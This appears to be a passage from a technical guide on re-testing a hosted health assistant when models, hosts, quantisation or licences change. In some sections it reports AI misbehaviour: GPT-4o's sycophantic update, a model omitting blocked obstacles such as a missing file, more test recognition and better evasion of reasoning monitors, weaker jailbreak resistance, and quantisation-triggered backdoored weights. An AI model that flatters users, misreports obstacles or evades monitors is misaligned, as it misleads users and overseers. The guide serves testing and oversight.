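A provider may also consider a change harmless when the team would not. In a 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference on the site Apidog, changes in a model's behaviour between snapshots count as backwards-compatible. They are compatible in the software sense, because the customer's program keeps running, but a team that searched the changelog only for "breaking changes" could overlook a new snapshot that gives twice as many harmful answers.

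Moving to a new model can remove a setting that the approval relied on. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of its API rejects the temperature setting. Under earlier API versions, models from Claude 4.7 onwards already rejected any value except the default. If the assistant's baseline specifies a temperature of zero, the team can't use that setting with Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing the new model with that baseline would then mix the effects of the new weights and the new temperature. To separate them, the team can rerun the old model at the default temperature while that model is still available.

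### Retirement and forced migration

A snapshot lasts only until the provider retires it. The GPT-5 snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish minimum notice periods:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
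| OpenAI, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 10 November 2026 to 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Well-known models may also get less than six months' notice. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots three months later, on 14 January 2027.

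Hosts have their own rules. In March 2026, DigitalOcean's policy gave 14 days' notice, barely enough for one round of the team's tests. Microsoft allowed more time, guaranteeing in April 2026 that generally available versions of OpenAI's models on Azure would stay available for at least 12 months, and for another six months for existing customers.

Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error, which is inconvenient but safer than a redirection like Together AI's, because the change is obvious. The alias `claude-sonnet-4-5` stopped working on 30 November 2026 together with its snapshot, although Anthropic could have pointed it to a newer Sonnet model. If the assistant had still been using that alias, its hard questions would have gone unanswered until somebody acted. An engineer might then have restored service by switching to the recommended replacement, leaving the assistant running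 on a model that nobody had reviewed.

Other parts of a system can disappear with the model. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they are based on. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-serve customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs. A team with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has until then to start training a successor on OpenAI's self-serve platform, and loses the old version eight days later. OpenAI also scheduled its hosted evaluation tools and its store of reusable prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers who kept their regression set and standing instructions there had to move both elsewhere before they could test a replacement properly.

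Search can depend on a hosted model too. An embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. Lists from two embedding models aren't comparable, so if the provider retires the model a team uses, the team has to rebuild the whole index. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post passing on an email from OpenAI about shutdowns in 2026, includes a correction that one embedding model is not being retired. A team should check a reported retirement against the official list before it starts rebuilding.

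Sixty days is enough for two weeks of testing if the first candidate passes. It leaves much less spare time if the candidate fails and the team has to rewrite its prompts or try another supplier. If the assistant also needs a new conformity assessment from an outside body, sixty days will almost certainly be too short. The work should therefore start when a plausible successor comes out, without waiting for the retirement notice.

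OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the model list that customers can fetch through the API, so the team's software can check it every day. Anthropic publishes a date for each active model and doesn't expect to retire the model before then. For Claude Fable 5.2, the date is 9 November 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and remains available, but anyone who relies on it could get 60 days' notice at any time and should already have tested a replacement.

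### The same model at another host

A team that is short of time may be able to get the old model from another provider. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. Bedrock also kept one of Cohere's Command R models for eleven months after Cohere stopped serving it.

Moving to another host postpones the migration, but it also changes the system. Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the two hosts can block different questions even when they run the same GPT-5 model. The numerical precision of the weights can also differ. Before switching, the team should run its regression set on the new host, along with ordinary questions about overdoses and poisons that a stricter filter might block.

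### Linking an evaluation to the version served

A team that has to migrate quickly would like to rely on the provider's own safety evaluation of the replacement. To do so, it must know that the provider tested the same version it now serves. In their August 2026 scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall studied whether outsiders can confirm this.

One person used public documents and ordinary API access to score nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions about versions, changelogs, retirement, safety evaluations and similar matters. The same person scored seven hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI, on four separate questions. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently.

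| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
|---|---:|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can fix | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to link an API answer to the evaluation of the version served | 0 |

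OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (its public safety report on the model) gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers request names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced the results. A customer therefore can't tell from the card whether the results apply to the version it is using.

Anthropic is the only company that names the version tested, and it only partly meets the criterion. It reports evaluating the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even when the version is clearly named, customers have to trust the company that the API serves that version with the same filters and system prompt.

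Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety in it. Abraham and Bucknall give two different figures, three and four, for how many describe changes in the behaviour of individual versions. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

The total scores, which range from 8 points for Meta to 23 out of 37 for OpenAI, deserve less weight than these counts. Only one person did the scoring, so a gap of a point or two means little. Cohere comes first by percentage and OpenAI by points, because two questions don't apply to Cohere. A low score shows only that outsiders can't see what a company does, not that it tests badly. The zeros are more reliable, since Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples before recording a zero.

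The model host Replicate provides a closer link because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. It also keeps old versions available, so a customer can request exactly the version it tested. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash. The assistant's hosted model has no such hash. The team can use the system card to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

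### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic passed most of OpenAI's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

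Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. It launched the new version on the strength of the automated and A/B test results, despite the expert testers' unease.

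The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just trained the model to improve. A model trained to please users will do well in a release test that uses the same kind of feedback. If user satisfaction rises after an update, the assistant's team should therefore check whether the clinician's grades have risen too.

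OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see problems in the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A team running its regression set every Wednesday would have missed the faulty version, because it would have tested the day before the rollout began and the day after the rollback ended.

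Within a week, ChatGPT users got at least three configurations of GPT-4o: the updated model, the updated model with a changed prompt, and the old model. To investigate a complaint from that period, a company would need the time of each answer as well as its text. The update was made in ChatGPT, so a product that used a fixed snapshot through the API should not have been affected.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations.

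There are signs that OpenAI has followed through on disclosure. It announced a change to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, and its *Deployment safety* lists October 2026 safety updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had already released. Outsiders can't tell from these disclosures whether OpenAI made other updates without announcing them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and mixed results

A team may also choose an upgrade because it is cheaper or more capable, then find that some of its safety behaviour is worse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices are 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. On a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. The assistant's team would be under some pressure to switch.

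According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

That fault would matter a lot in the health assistant. If a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the drug-interaction checker fails to respond, the model might answer from memory without mentioning the failure. The user would then think that the assistant had checked. The team can test for this by switching the checker off and asking the same questions. Since the assistant doesn't run inside Codex, the team would have to write its own version of the extra instructions and repeat the test with them.

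Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, finds further cause for concern. OpenAI found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and changed what the models refuse in response. That change calls for testing with harmful requests, in case the fix is incomplete, and with ordinary medical questions, in case the models now refuse too much.

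GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These findings weaken the team's evidence. If the assistant's approval relied on such a monitor, the monitor may now miss more problems, so the team has to re-test it as well as the model.

OpenAI summarises the new models as performing similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the task to become harder. He may be right, but the scores alone can't show it. The more immediate problem for a downstream team is that a model with similar results on most evaluations can still be much worse in the one behaviour the team's product depends on.

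The previous upgrade looked better, with OpenAI reporting that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A team satisfied with that upgrade would still have had no grounds for skipping its tests on the next one.

### Questions sent to a weaker model

Some providers send part of their traffic to a different model. Anthropic's apps, for example, do this with most questions that Anthropic's safety checks block for Claude Fable 5. If the assistant's team sets up the same fallback through the API, the team has two hosted models to approve.

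When a hosted API sends some requests to a weaker fallback model, the published scores may describe only the stronger model. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI observed that Claude Fable 5.2's results on the professional-work test excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Excluding those tasks is a sensible way to measure Fable 5.2, but customers also get the fallback model's answers.

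An overall error rate can hide a poor fallback. Suppose that the assistant sends 10,000 hard questions a month to the stronger model, which makes a serious error in 1% of its answers. The safety checks divert 200 of the questions to a fallback with an error rate of 6%:

- Stronger model: 9,800 × 1% = 98 errors
- Fallback: 200 × 6% = 12 errors
- Total: 110 errors, or 1.1%

The total is only slightly higher than the 100 errors expected without the fallback, so a random sample of conversations probably wouldn't reveal the problem. But in a health assistant, the filter is likely to divert questions about poisons, infections and overdoses, where mistakes are most dangerous. Users now get six times as many mistakes on the diverted questions.

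The team should therefore run the full regression set through the fallback, including long conversations in which the model changes halfway. It should also log which model gave each answer. If a stricter filter raised the share of traffic diverted to the fallback from 2% to 8%, the monthly errors in this example would rise to 140 without any change to either model. A jump in that share is a good reason for a targeted re-test, and the team can measure it from the logs without sending any test prompts.

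### Losing a model without notice

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The models were presumably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days before the order. Anthropic's 60-day notice period for retiring models did not help customers, because the company had not chosen to retire them.

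If the assistant had been using one of the two, the team would have needed another way to handle hard questions for 19 days. Many systems switch automatically to a second model when the first stops responding. Engineers often set this up to keep a service running, without thinking of it as a safety decision. The switch takes seconds and can affect every user at once. That leaves no time for two weeks of tests, so the assistant would be answering with a combination that no reviewer had approved.

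For that reason, adding an untested fallback should trigger a re-review, even if the main model is working well. The team should test the fallback with the assistant's real prompts, tools and index, and record it in the approved baseline. If the team finds an untested fallback in a live system, it should disable the automatic switch until the tests are finished. Until then, telling users that the assistant can't currently answer difficult questions, and advising them to ask a pharmacist or doctor, is safer than using an untested model.

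The June withdrawal also shows how a fallback can fail. A team that used one of Anthropic's two most advanced models as the fallback for the other would have lost both on the same day. An older Anthropic model might not have lasted either. According to Anthropic's retirement table, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shut down on 15 June, three days after the order, as the company had announced in April. The fallback should preferably come from a different supplier, and the team needs to track its retirement date and re-test it whenever its version changes.

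Switching back to a restored model is another change. When the withdrawn models returned on 1 July, customers couldn't tell from the names alone whether Anthropic had altered the filters during the gap. The team would have had a tested fallback already answering questions, so it could have run the full regression set on the restored model before sending users back to it.

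## Changes to the infrastructure that runs the model

The health assistant's everyday questions go to an open-weight model on a rented host. Suppose the team moves this model to a cheaper host. The new host may store the weights at lower precision, run them with different software or lack a filter that the old host applied. Any of these can change the answers users get, even though the model's developer hasn't released a new version and the model name in the assistant's requests may stay the same.

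### How the same weights can give different answers

Lower precision or different hardware slightly changes the scores that a model gives to possible next words. The top-scoring word usually stays the same, but when two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the answer depends on which one the model picks. For example, an answer that would have started with "You shouldn't" might start with "You can" instead.

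Hosts also choose their own default sampling settings, and specifying every setting helps only if the host applies them. *API-TAIL* classified 36 endpoints for two open models and found that ten used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Any of these would depart from the assistant's baseline, though none is necessarily dishonest. To check whether the host applies the requested temperature, the team can send one open-ended prompt twenty times at zero and twenty times at one. If the answers vary equally in both batches, the host is probably ignoring the setting.

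The context limit is the most text a model can take in at once, and it depends on the host as well as the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that hosts of the same open model differed more in context length, speed and error handling than in price. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The longest input an endpoint could handle with at least 90% accuracy ranged from 90,000 to 130,000 tokens. If the assistant's new host silently cuts off text above its limit, the model may lose the start of a long conversation. An error message would be safer because the team would notice it.

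Hosts commonly avoid repeating work by caching the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, which shouldn't affect the answer unless the cache has a bug. Semantic caching is riskier, because the host returns a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. It may match two questions about the same painkiller even though only one of the users has kidney disease. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that the host Fireworks AI disclosed using semantic caching. The assistant's team should ask a new host to turn it off.

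### What quantisation does to refusals

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and stores a shared scale for each small group of weights. This shrinks a model with 8 billion parameters from 16 gigabytes to about 4.5.

Simple methods round each weight to the nearest available value. AWQ and GPTQ, two common alternatives, use sample text to choose the rounded values. The program llama.cpp has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M and Q8_0, whose names give the approximate number of bits per weight.

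Quantising a model can make it refuse fewer harmful requests without noticeably lowering the quality of its text. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantised copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while text quality fell by no more than two points or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. A team that checked only the quality of the answers would probably have approved the worst copy, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.

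Refusals can also increase. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small models with their 4-bit copies in two tests. The first test gave the models 562 harmful requests, each with the opening words of a compliant answer, and measured how often they continued the answer. Qwen2.5-3B continued it 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits.

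The second test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model start its own answer. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at full precision but only 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

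Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. Random errors of the same size shifted the models' behaviour in both directions, with an average effect close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors pushed behaviour the opposite way, though neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original. The effect therefore seems to depend on the specific errors a method makes in a given model. Rounding errors half the normal size still made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, though they barely affected its predictions of ordinary text.

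The two studies got different results for the same model and quantization methods. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no significant change. With GPTQ, Kadadekar's copy refused 21 points less often, but Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The studies used different prompts and probably different conversion software, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the team can't predict how the model will behave if the host tells it only that the copy is "4-bit AWQ".

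### Which precisions carry more risk

| Precision or method | Kadadekar: largest change in refusals, as graded by a language model | Kaya: change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2.6 points | None significant after correction for multiple tests |
| llama.cpp, 5 and 6 bits | 2.7 points | Not tested |
| llama.cpp, Q4_K_M | 2.7 points, but one copy in six failed the wider safety checks | None significant in two models |
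| 4-bit, simple rounding | Not tested | One model up 6 points, one down 10, one unchanged |
| 4-bit, AWQ or GPTQ | 57 points | From 5 points down to 5 points up |
| llama.cpp, 3-bit | 8 points | Not tested |
| llama.cpp, 2-bit | 16 points | Not tested |

Kadadekar measured refusals in two ways. The table uses a language model's grades. The 68-point drop for the GPTQ copy comes from the paper's other measure, on which one 3-bit copy also dropped 14 points.

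Eight-bit quantization looks like the safest option, and copies quantized with AWQ or GPTQ need the most scrutiny. However, the models tested were all small, and the grading was mostly automatic. When Kaya read a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the estimated increase in harmful ones was 19 points, compared with 6 from the grading model. The estimate of 19 is very uncertain, but it suggests that automatic grading can understate the increase.

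Other research supports testing each copy. Kaya cites an audit of 66 quantised models that found that no quantisation method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work that found moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

An 8-bit copy can still be less accurate. In *Token Arena*, six 8-bit endpoints scored on average 5.5 points lower than 13 higher-precision endpoints on one maths test and 9 points lower on a harder one. There was no gap on a general-knowledge test. The exact numbers are doubtful because the paper gives two different figures for the widest gap on the harder test, and the hosts may have differed in more than precision. A health assistant calculates doses, so its team should still include calculations among the tests it repeats.

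The team also needs to test the copy that the host serves. Kaya cites research showing that an attacker can design weights that behave well at full precision but misbehave once someone quantises them. Testing only the team's own full-precision download would miss this misbehaviour.

The team can get an early warning with little effort by checking stored refusals. In Kadadekar's worst copies, refusals no longer opened with the same few phrases and became longer and more varied. A score based on these changes flagged all ten copies that had lost refusals while keeping most of their quality, and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. Kadadekar set its thresholds on the same copies, so the team would have to recalibrate it. Even then, the score can only help decide which copies to test first.

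### Anthropic's three faults

A host can also change a model's answers by accident. In August 2025, users began to report worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames infrastructure faults alone:

| Fault | Cause | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for a forthcoming context limit of 1 million tokens | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
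| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A misconfiguration occasionally gave unlikely words a high probability | No share published; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September |
| Missing words, from late August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most likely next word | No share published; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first fault worse. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than average. Customers of other hosts were less affected. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

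Engineers caused the third fault while trying to repair an older one. In December 2024 they added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely word. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper bug. Whether that bug appeared depended on which operations ran beforehand and even on whether debugging tools were on.

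Anthropic concedes that it relied too heavily on noisy tests and that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

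The assistant's regression set would probably have missed the misrouting too. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, only about three of its 400 prompts would have reached the wrong servers. Even if all three had changed from refusal to compliance, the paired test would not have raised an alarm, because it needs six such changes. In the worst hour, about 64 prompts would have reached the wrong servers. Smaller test runs spread through the day are more likely to catch such a peak than one weekly run.

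Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones and promised to run them continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters, because the second fault could put Thai words into English answers. Finally, it switched to a more exact but slightly less efficient way of choosing words.

The postmortem gives no figures for refusals or harmful answers, so customers can't tell whether the faults made Claude less safe. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. When a supplier confirms a fault like this, the assistant's team should rerun its tests. It should also have a clinician read a sample of conversations from the affected dates, because tests of the repaired service can't show what users were told during the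 fault.

### Whether a host serves the model it names

The team can compare a host's answers with those of the published weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin send the same prompts to both, collect about ten answers to each prompt, and measure how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character. If S is the average similarity, a simplified version of their distance is:

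distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

Suppose reference answers match each other at 40% of positions, the host's answers match each other at 50%, and answers from the two sources match at 35%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.20. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a distance at least that large appears.

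In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven (35%) differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test doesn't show the cause, which might be quantisation, a hidden watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. A large distance also doesn't always mean worse answers, since distance correlated only moderately with accuracy on a coding test.

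These endpoints are more than two years old, but newer studies have found similar problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same method to three "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer well-known companies' models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini answered maths and science questions differently from the official ones. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were spread over 29 endpoints, so a host that passes when the team signs up may not pass three months later.

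Passing the test doesn't prove that a host is serving the model as advertised. In *API-TAIL*'s trials, an adapted version of the test never detected a host that sent 10% of requests to another model, once the researchers had allowed for legitimate differences in settings. The researchers were comparing the test with their own method, so they had an interest in the result. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a buyer's chance of detecting lower precision from the output text alone depends on the model and the prompts.

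The most useful comparison for the assistant's move is between the old host and the new one, because the approval was based on the old host's answers. The 2024 audits cost less than a dollar each, so the team can afford to compare the hosts before it signs a contract. If the answers differ, the team can use the regression set to check whether the difference affects safety.

### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

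Developers of open-weight models also have a reason to check hosts, since users blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to companies that serve its Kimi K2 models and compares the results with those from Moonshot's API. It checks how closely each host matches Moonshot's API on when the model calls a tool, and whether the calls have the correct format.

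Moonshot's own API doesn't give exactly the same results every time. On repeated runs of K2 0905, the September 2025 version, the agreement score averaged 84%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%. In November 2025, ten of twelve outside hosts passed. The two that failed were Groq, with 69.5%, and Nebius, with 50.6%.

Four of the ten providers that passed, including Together AI and Baseten, produced badly formatted tool calls about 28% of the time. In the health assistant, such a call might never reach the drug-interaction checker. A provider's results for one model also don't carry over to another. DeepInfra formatted every call correctly for K2 0905 but only 87% for the related K2 Thinking.

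Moonshot competes with these hosts to sell access to its models, so it has an interest in the ranking. It has published the method and half of the test requests, so customers can repeat the comparison.

Some hosts may fail because of the software they use. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. In the test, K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's API but only 218 in the first attempt on vLLM. The main cause was a missing marker that tells the model to start its answer. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's files explicitly declare, so it had dropped the instruction to add the marker. Fixing this and another formatting error raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000.

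More than 300 calls still failed the check. In some, the model had tried to call a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't offered in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

A team could easily lose a safeguard this way without knowing it existed. For example, an assistant might stop offering the model its messaging tool when a user declines to share information. The old host prevents the model from calling the tool after that, but on the new host the model might still call it, and the message would go out unless the assistant's own code rejected the call. The team should put this check in its own code so that it doesn't depend on the host.

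Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces Moonshot's later set of six checks. Moonshot had traced many poor benchmark results to wrong sampling settings, and then found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts. The new checks therefore cover settings, images, tool calls, coding and long answers, which can expose cache bugs and quantisation damage that short tests miss. None measures refusals, so a host could pass all six and still give more harmful answers than the host the team approved.

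### Changes that weaken oversight

Moving the model to a new host can have effects that don't show up in its answers. The assistant's approval assumed that a nurse would look at flagged conversations within a day. Suppose the old host delivered its logs every hour and the nurse needed up to 20 hours to reach a conversation, for a worst case of 21 hours. If the new host delivers logs once a day, the worst case becomes 44 hours. The team can check this by sending a made-up conversation about an overdose through the new system and timing how long it takes to reach the nurse.

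The new host may also log less than the old one. If it doesn't record blocked requests or the exact model version, the team can't investigate a complaint properly. The team should export its logs from the old host before closing the account, because that host may delete them afterwards.

**Filters.** The original safety tests measured the model and the old host's filter together. Suppose the filter produced 30 of the 392 refusals in the regression set. If the model answers half of those 30 requests without the filter, harmful answers rise from 8 to 23. The team can estimate the effect before the move if the old host marks blocked requests differently from the model's own refusals. Otherwise, it has to run the set on the new host and compare the results.

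**Region.** A host in another country may store users' health questions under different laws, even if it runs an identical model. Moving to another region of the same host can raise the same problem. The team should find out where the host processes questions, where it keeps logs and backups, and which staff can read them.

If an assistant switches to a fallback model when answers are slow to start, moving to a slower host can send more questions to the fallback, even though neither model has changed. On the fastest of *Token Arena*'s 19 endpoints, 99% of answers started within 0.42 seconds, and on the slowest within 1.20 seconds. If the assistant switched after one second, less than 1% of questions would go to the fallback on the fastest endpoint and more than 1% on the slowest.

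### Sorting the changes in a move between hosts

| What differs at the new host | Response |
|---|---|
| Price, billing or the layout of the control panel | Log entry |
| Faster answers, with the same precision, software and settings | Log entry |
| Different processors or a new version of the serving software | Targeted re-test of refusals, tool calls and long conversations |
| A shorter context limit | Targeted re-test with the longest conversations and retrieved passages |
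| Different sampling defaults | Log entry if the team sets every value and the host obeys; otherwise a targeted re-test of all generated answers |
| 8-bit weights in place of 16-bit | Targeted re-test of refusals, calculations and tool calls |
| Weights at 4 bits or below, or at a precision the host won't disclose | Full regression set, and a re-review if harmful answers or needless refusals increase |
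| No equivalent of the old host's filter or limits on tools | Re-review, unless the team adds its own safeguard and tests it |
| Another country, missing logs or slower human review | Re-review of the assumptions that the change affects |

The row for undisclosed precision will apply often, because Abraham and Bucknall found that incomplete disclosure of quantisation was one of the main gaps in hosts' transparency. The team can ask the host to state the precision in writing.

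Moving to a new host usually involves several of these changes at once, and the most serious one should determine the response. If the new host uses 8-bit weights, has no filter and stores its logs abroad, passing the refusal tests doesn't resolve the concerns about data and oversight. Good logs also don't make up for a model that has started answering questions about overdoses.

If test results get worse, the team can look for the cause by running the published weights at full precision on a rented machine, with the new host's software and settings. If the fault disappears, the new host's lower precision probably caused it, and the team can ask the host for an 8-bit version. If the fault remains, the software or settings are the more likely cause. The old host should keep serving users until the team has found a version that passes and the test conversation has reached the nurse in time.

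## Changes to licences and terms of use

Before moving to a new host, the assistant's team has to accept the host's terms and check the licence of the model it wants to run. Many organisations leave these documents to their lawyers, but some clauses affect safety. A change to one of those clauses can undermine the approval even if the assistant's answers stay the same.

### Terms that affect safety

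| Term | How a change could affect the assistant |
|---|---|
| Use restrictions | Customers may start using it in ways the reviewers thought nobody was allowed to |
| Duties to pass restrictions on | The team's own customer contracts may lose a ban, or need a new one |
| Limits on testing | The team may have to stop running its regression set |
| Data retention and logging | The provider may start keeping health questions, or stop keeping records the team needs |
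| Regional limits | The team may have no right to use the next version of a model |
| Rights to suspend access | The model for hard questions may disappear at short notice |
| Duties to update | The team may have to replace the version it approved |

A change to an API provider's data terms can cause problems whether the provider keeps more data or less. The reviewers assumed that the provider doesn't keep health questions, which would no longer be true if it began storing them for 30 days. If the provider stopped storing anything, users would gain privacy, but the team would have only its own logs for investigating harmful answers.

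Suspension clauses can also affect a team that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company limit or end access if it suspects a violation, and the policy covers the people who use a product as well as its developer. In principle, the team could lose access to the model it uses for hard questions because a few people misused the assistant. The tested fallback that guards against a government-ordered withdrawal would also help here.

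Many licence clauses don't affect safety. For example, Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires products to display "Built with Llama", a requirement that lawyers can handle alone.

### Licences that stay fixed and terms that change

The developer of an open-weight model usually attaches a licence to each version. Meta's Llama 4 licence took effect on 5 April 2025 and has no clause that lets Meta amend it, so a team that downloaded the model then can keep relying on the same text.

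A licence with fixed wording can still incorporate a document that changes. The Llama 4 licence requires users to follow a separate acceptable use policy but gives only its web address. For Llama 3, Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* gives the location of "the most recent copy", which suggests that the wording may change. The copy of Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* that comes with the weights on Hugging Face gives a different address for the policy from the copy on Meta's own site. The saved terms in the baseline should therefore include every document that a licence refers to.

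A licence can also end if the user breaks its terms. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover its open-weight Gemma models from before Gemma 4, let Google terminate the agreement for a breach. The user must then delete the model and anything derived from it, including other models trained to imitate it. Meta's licence has a similar clause.

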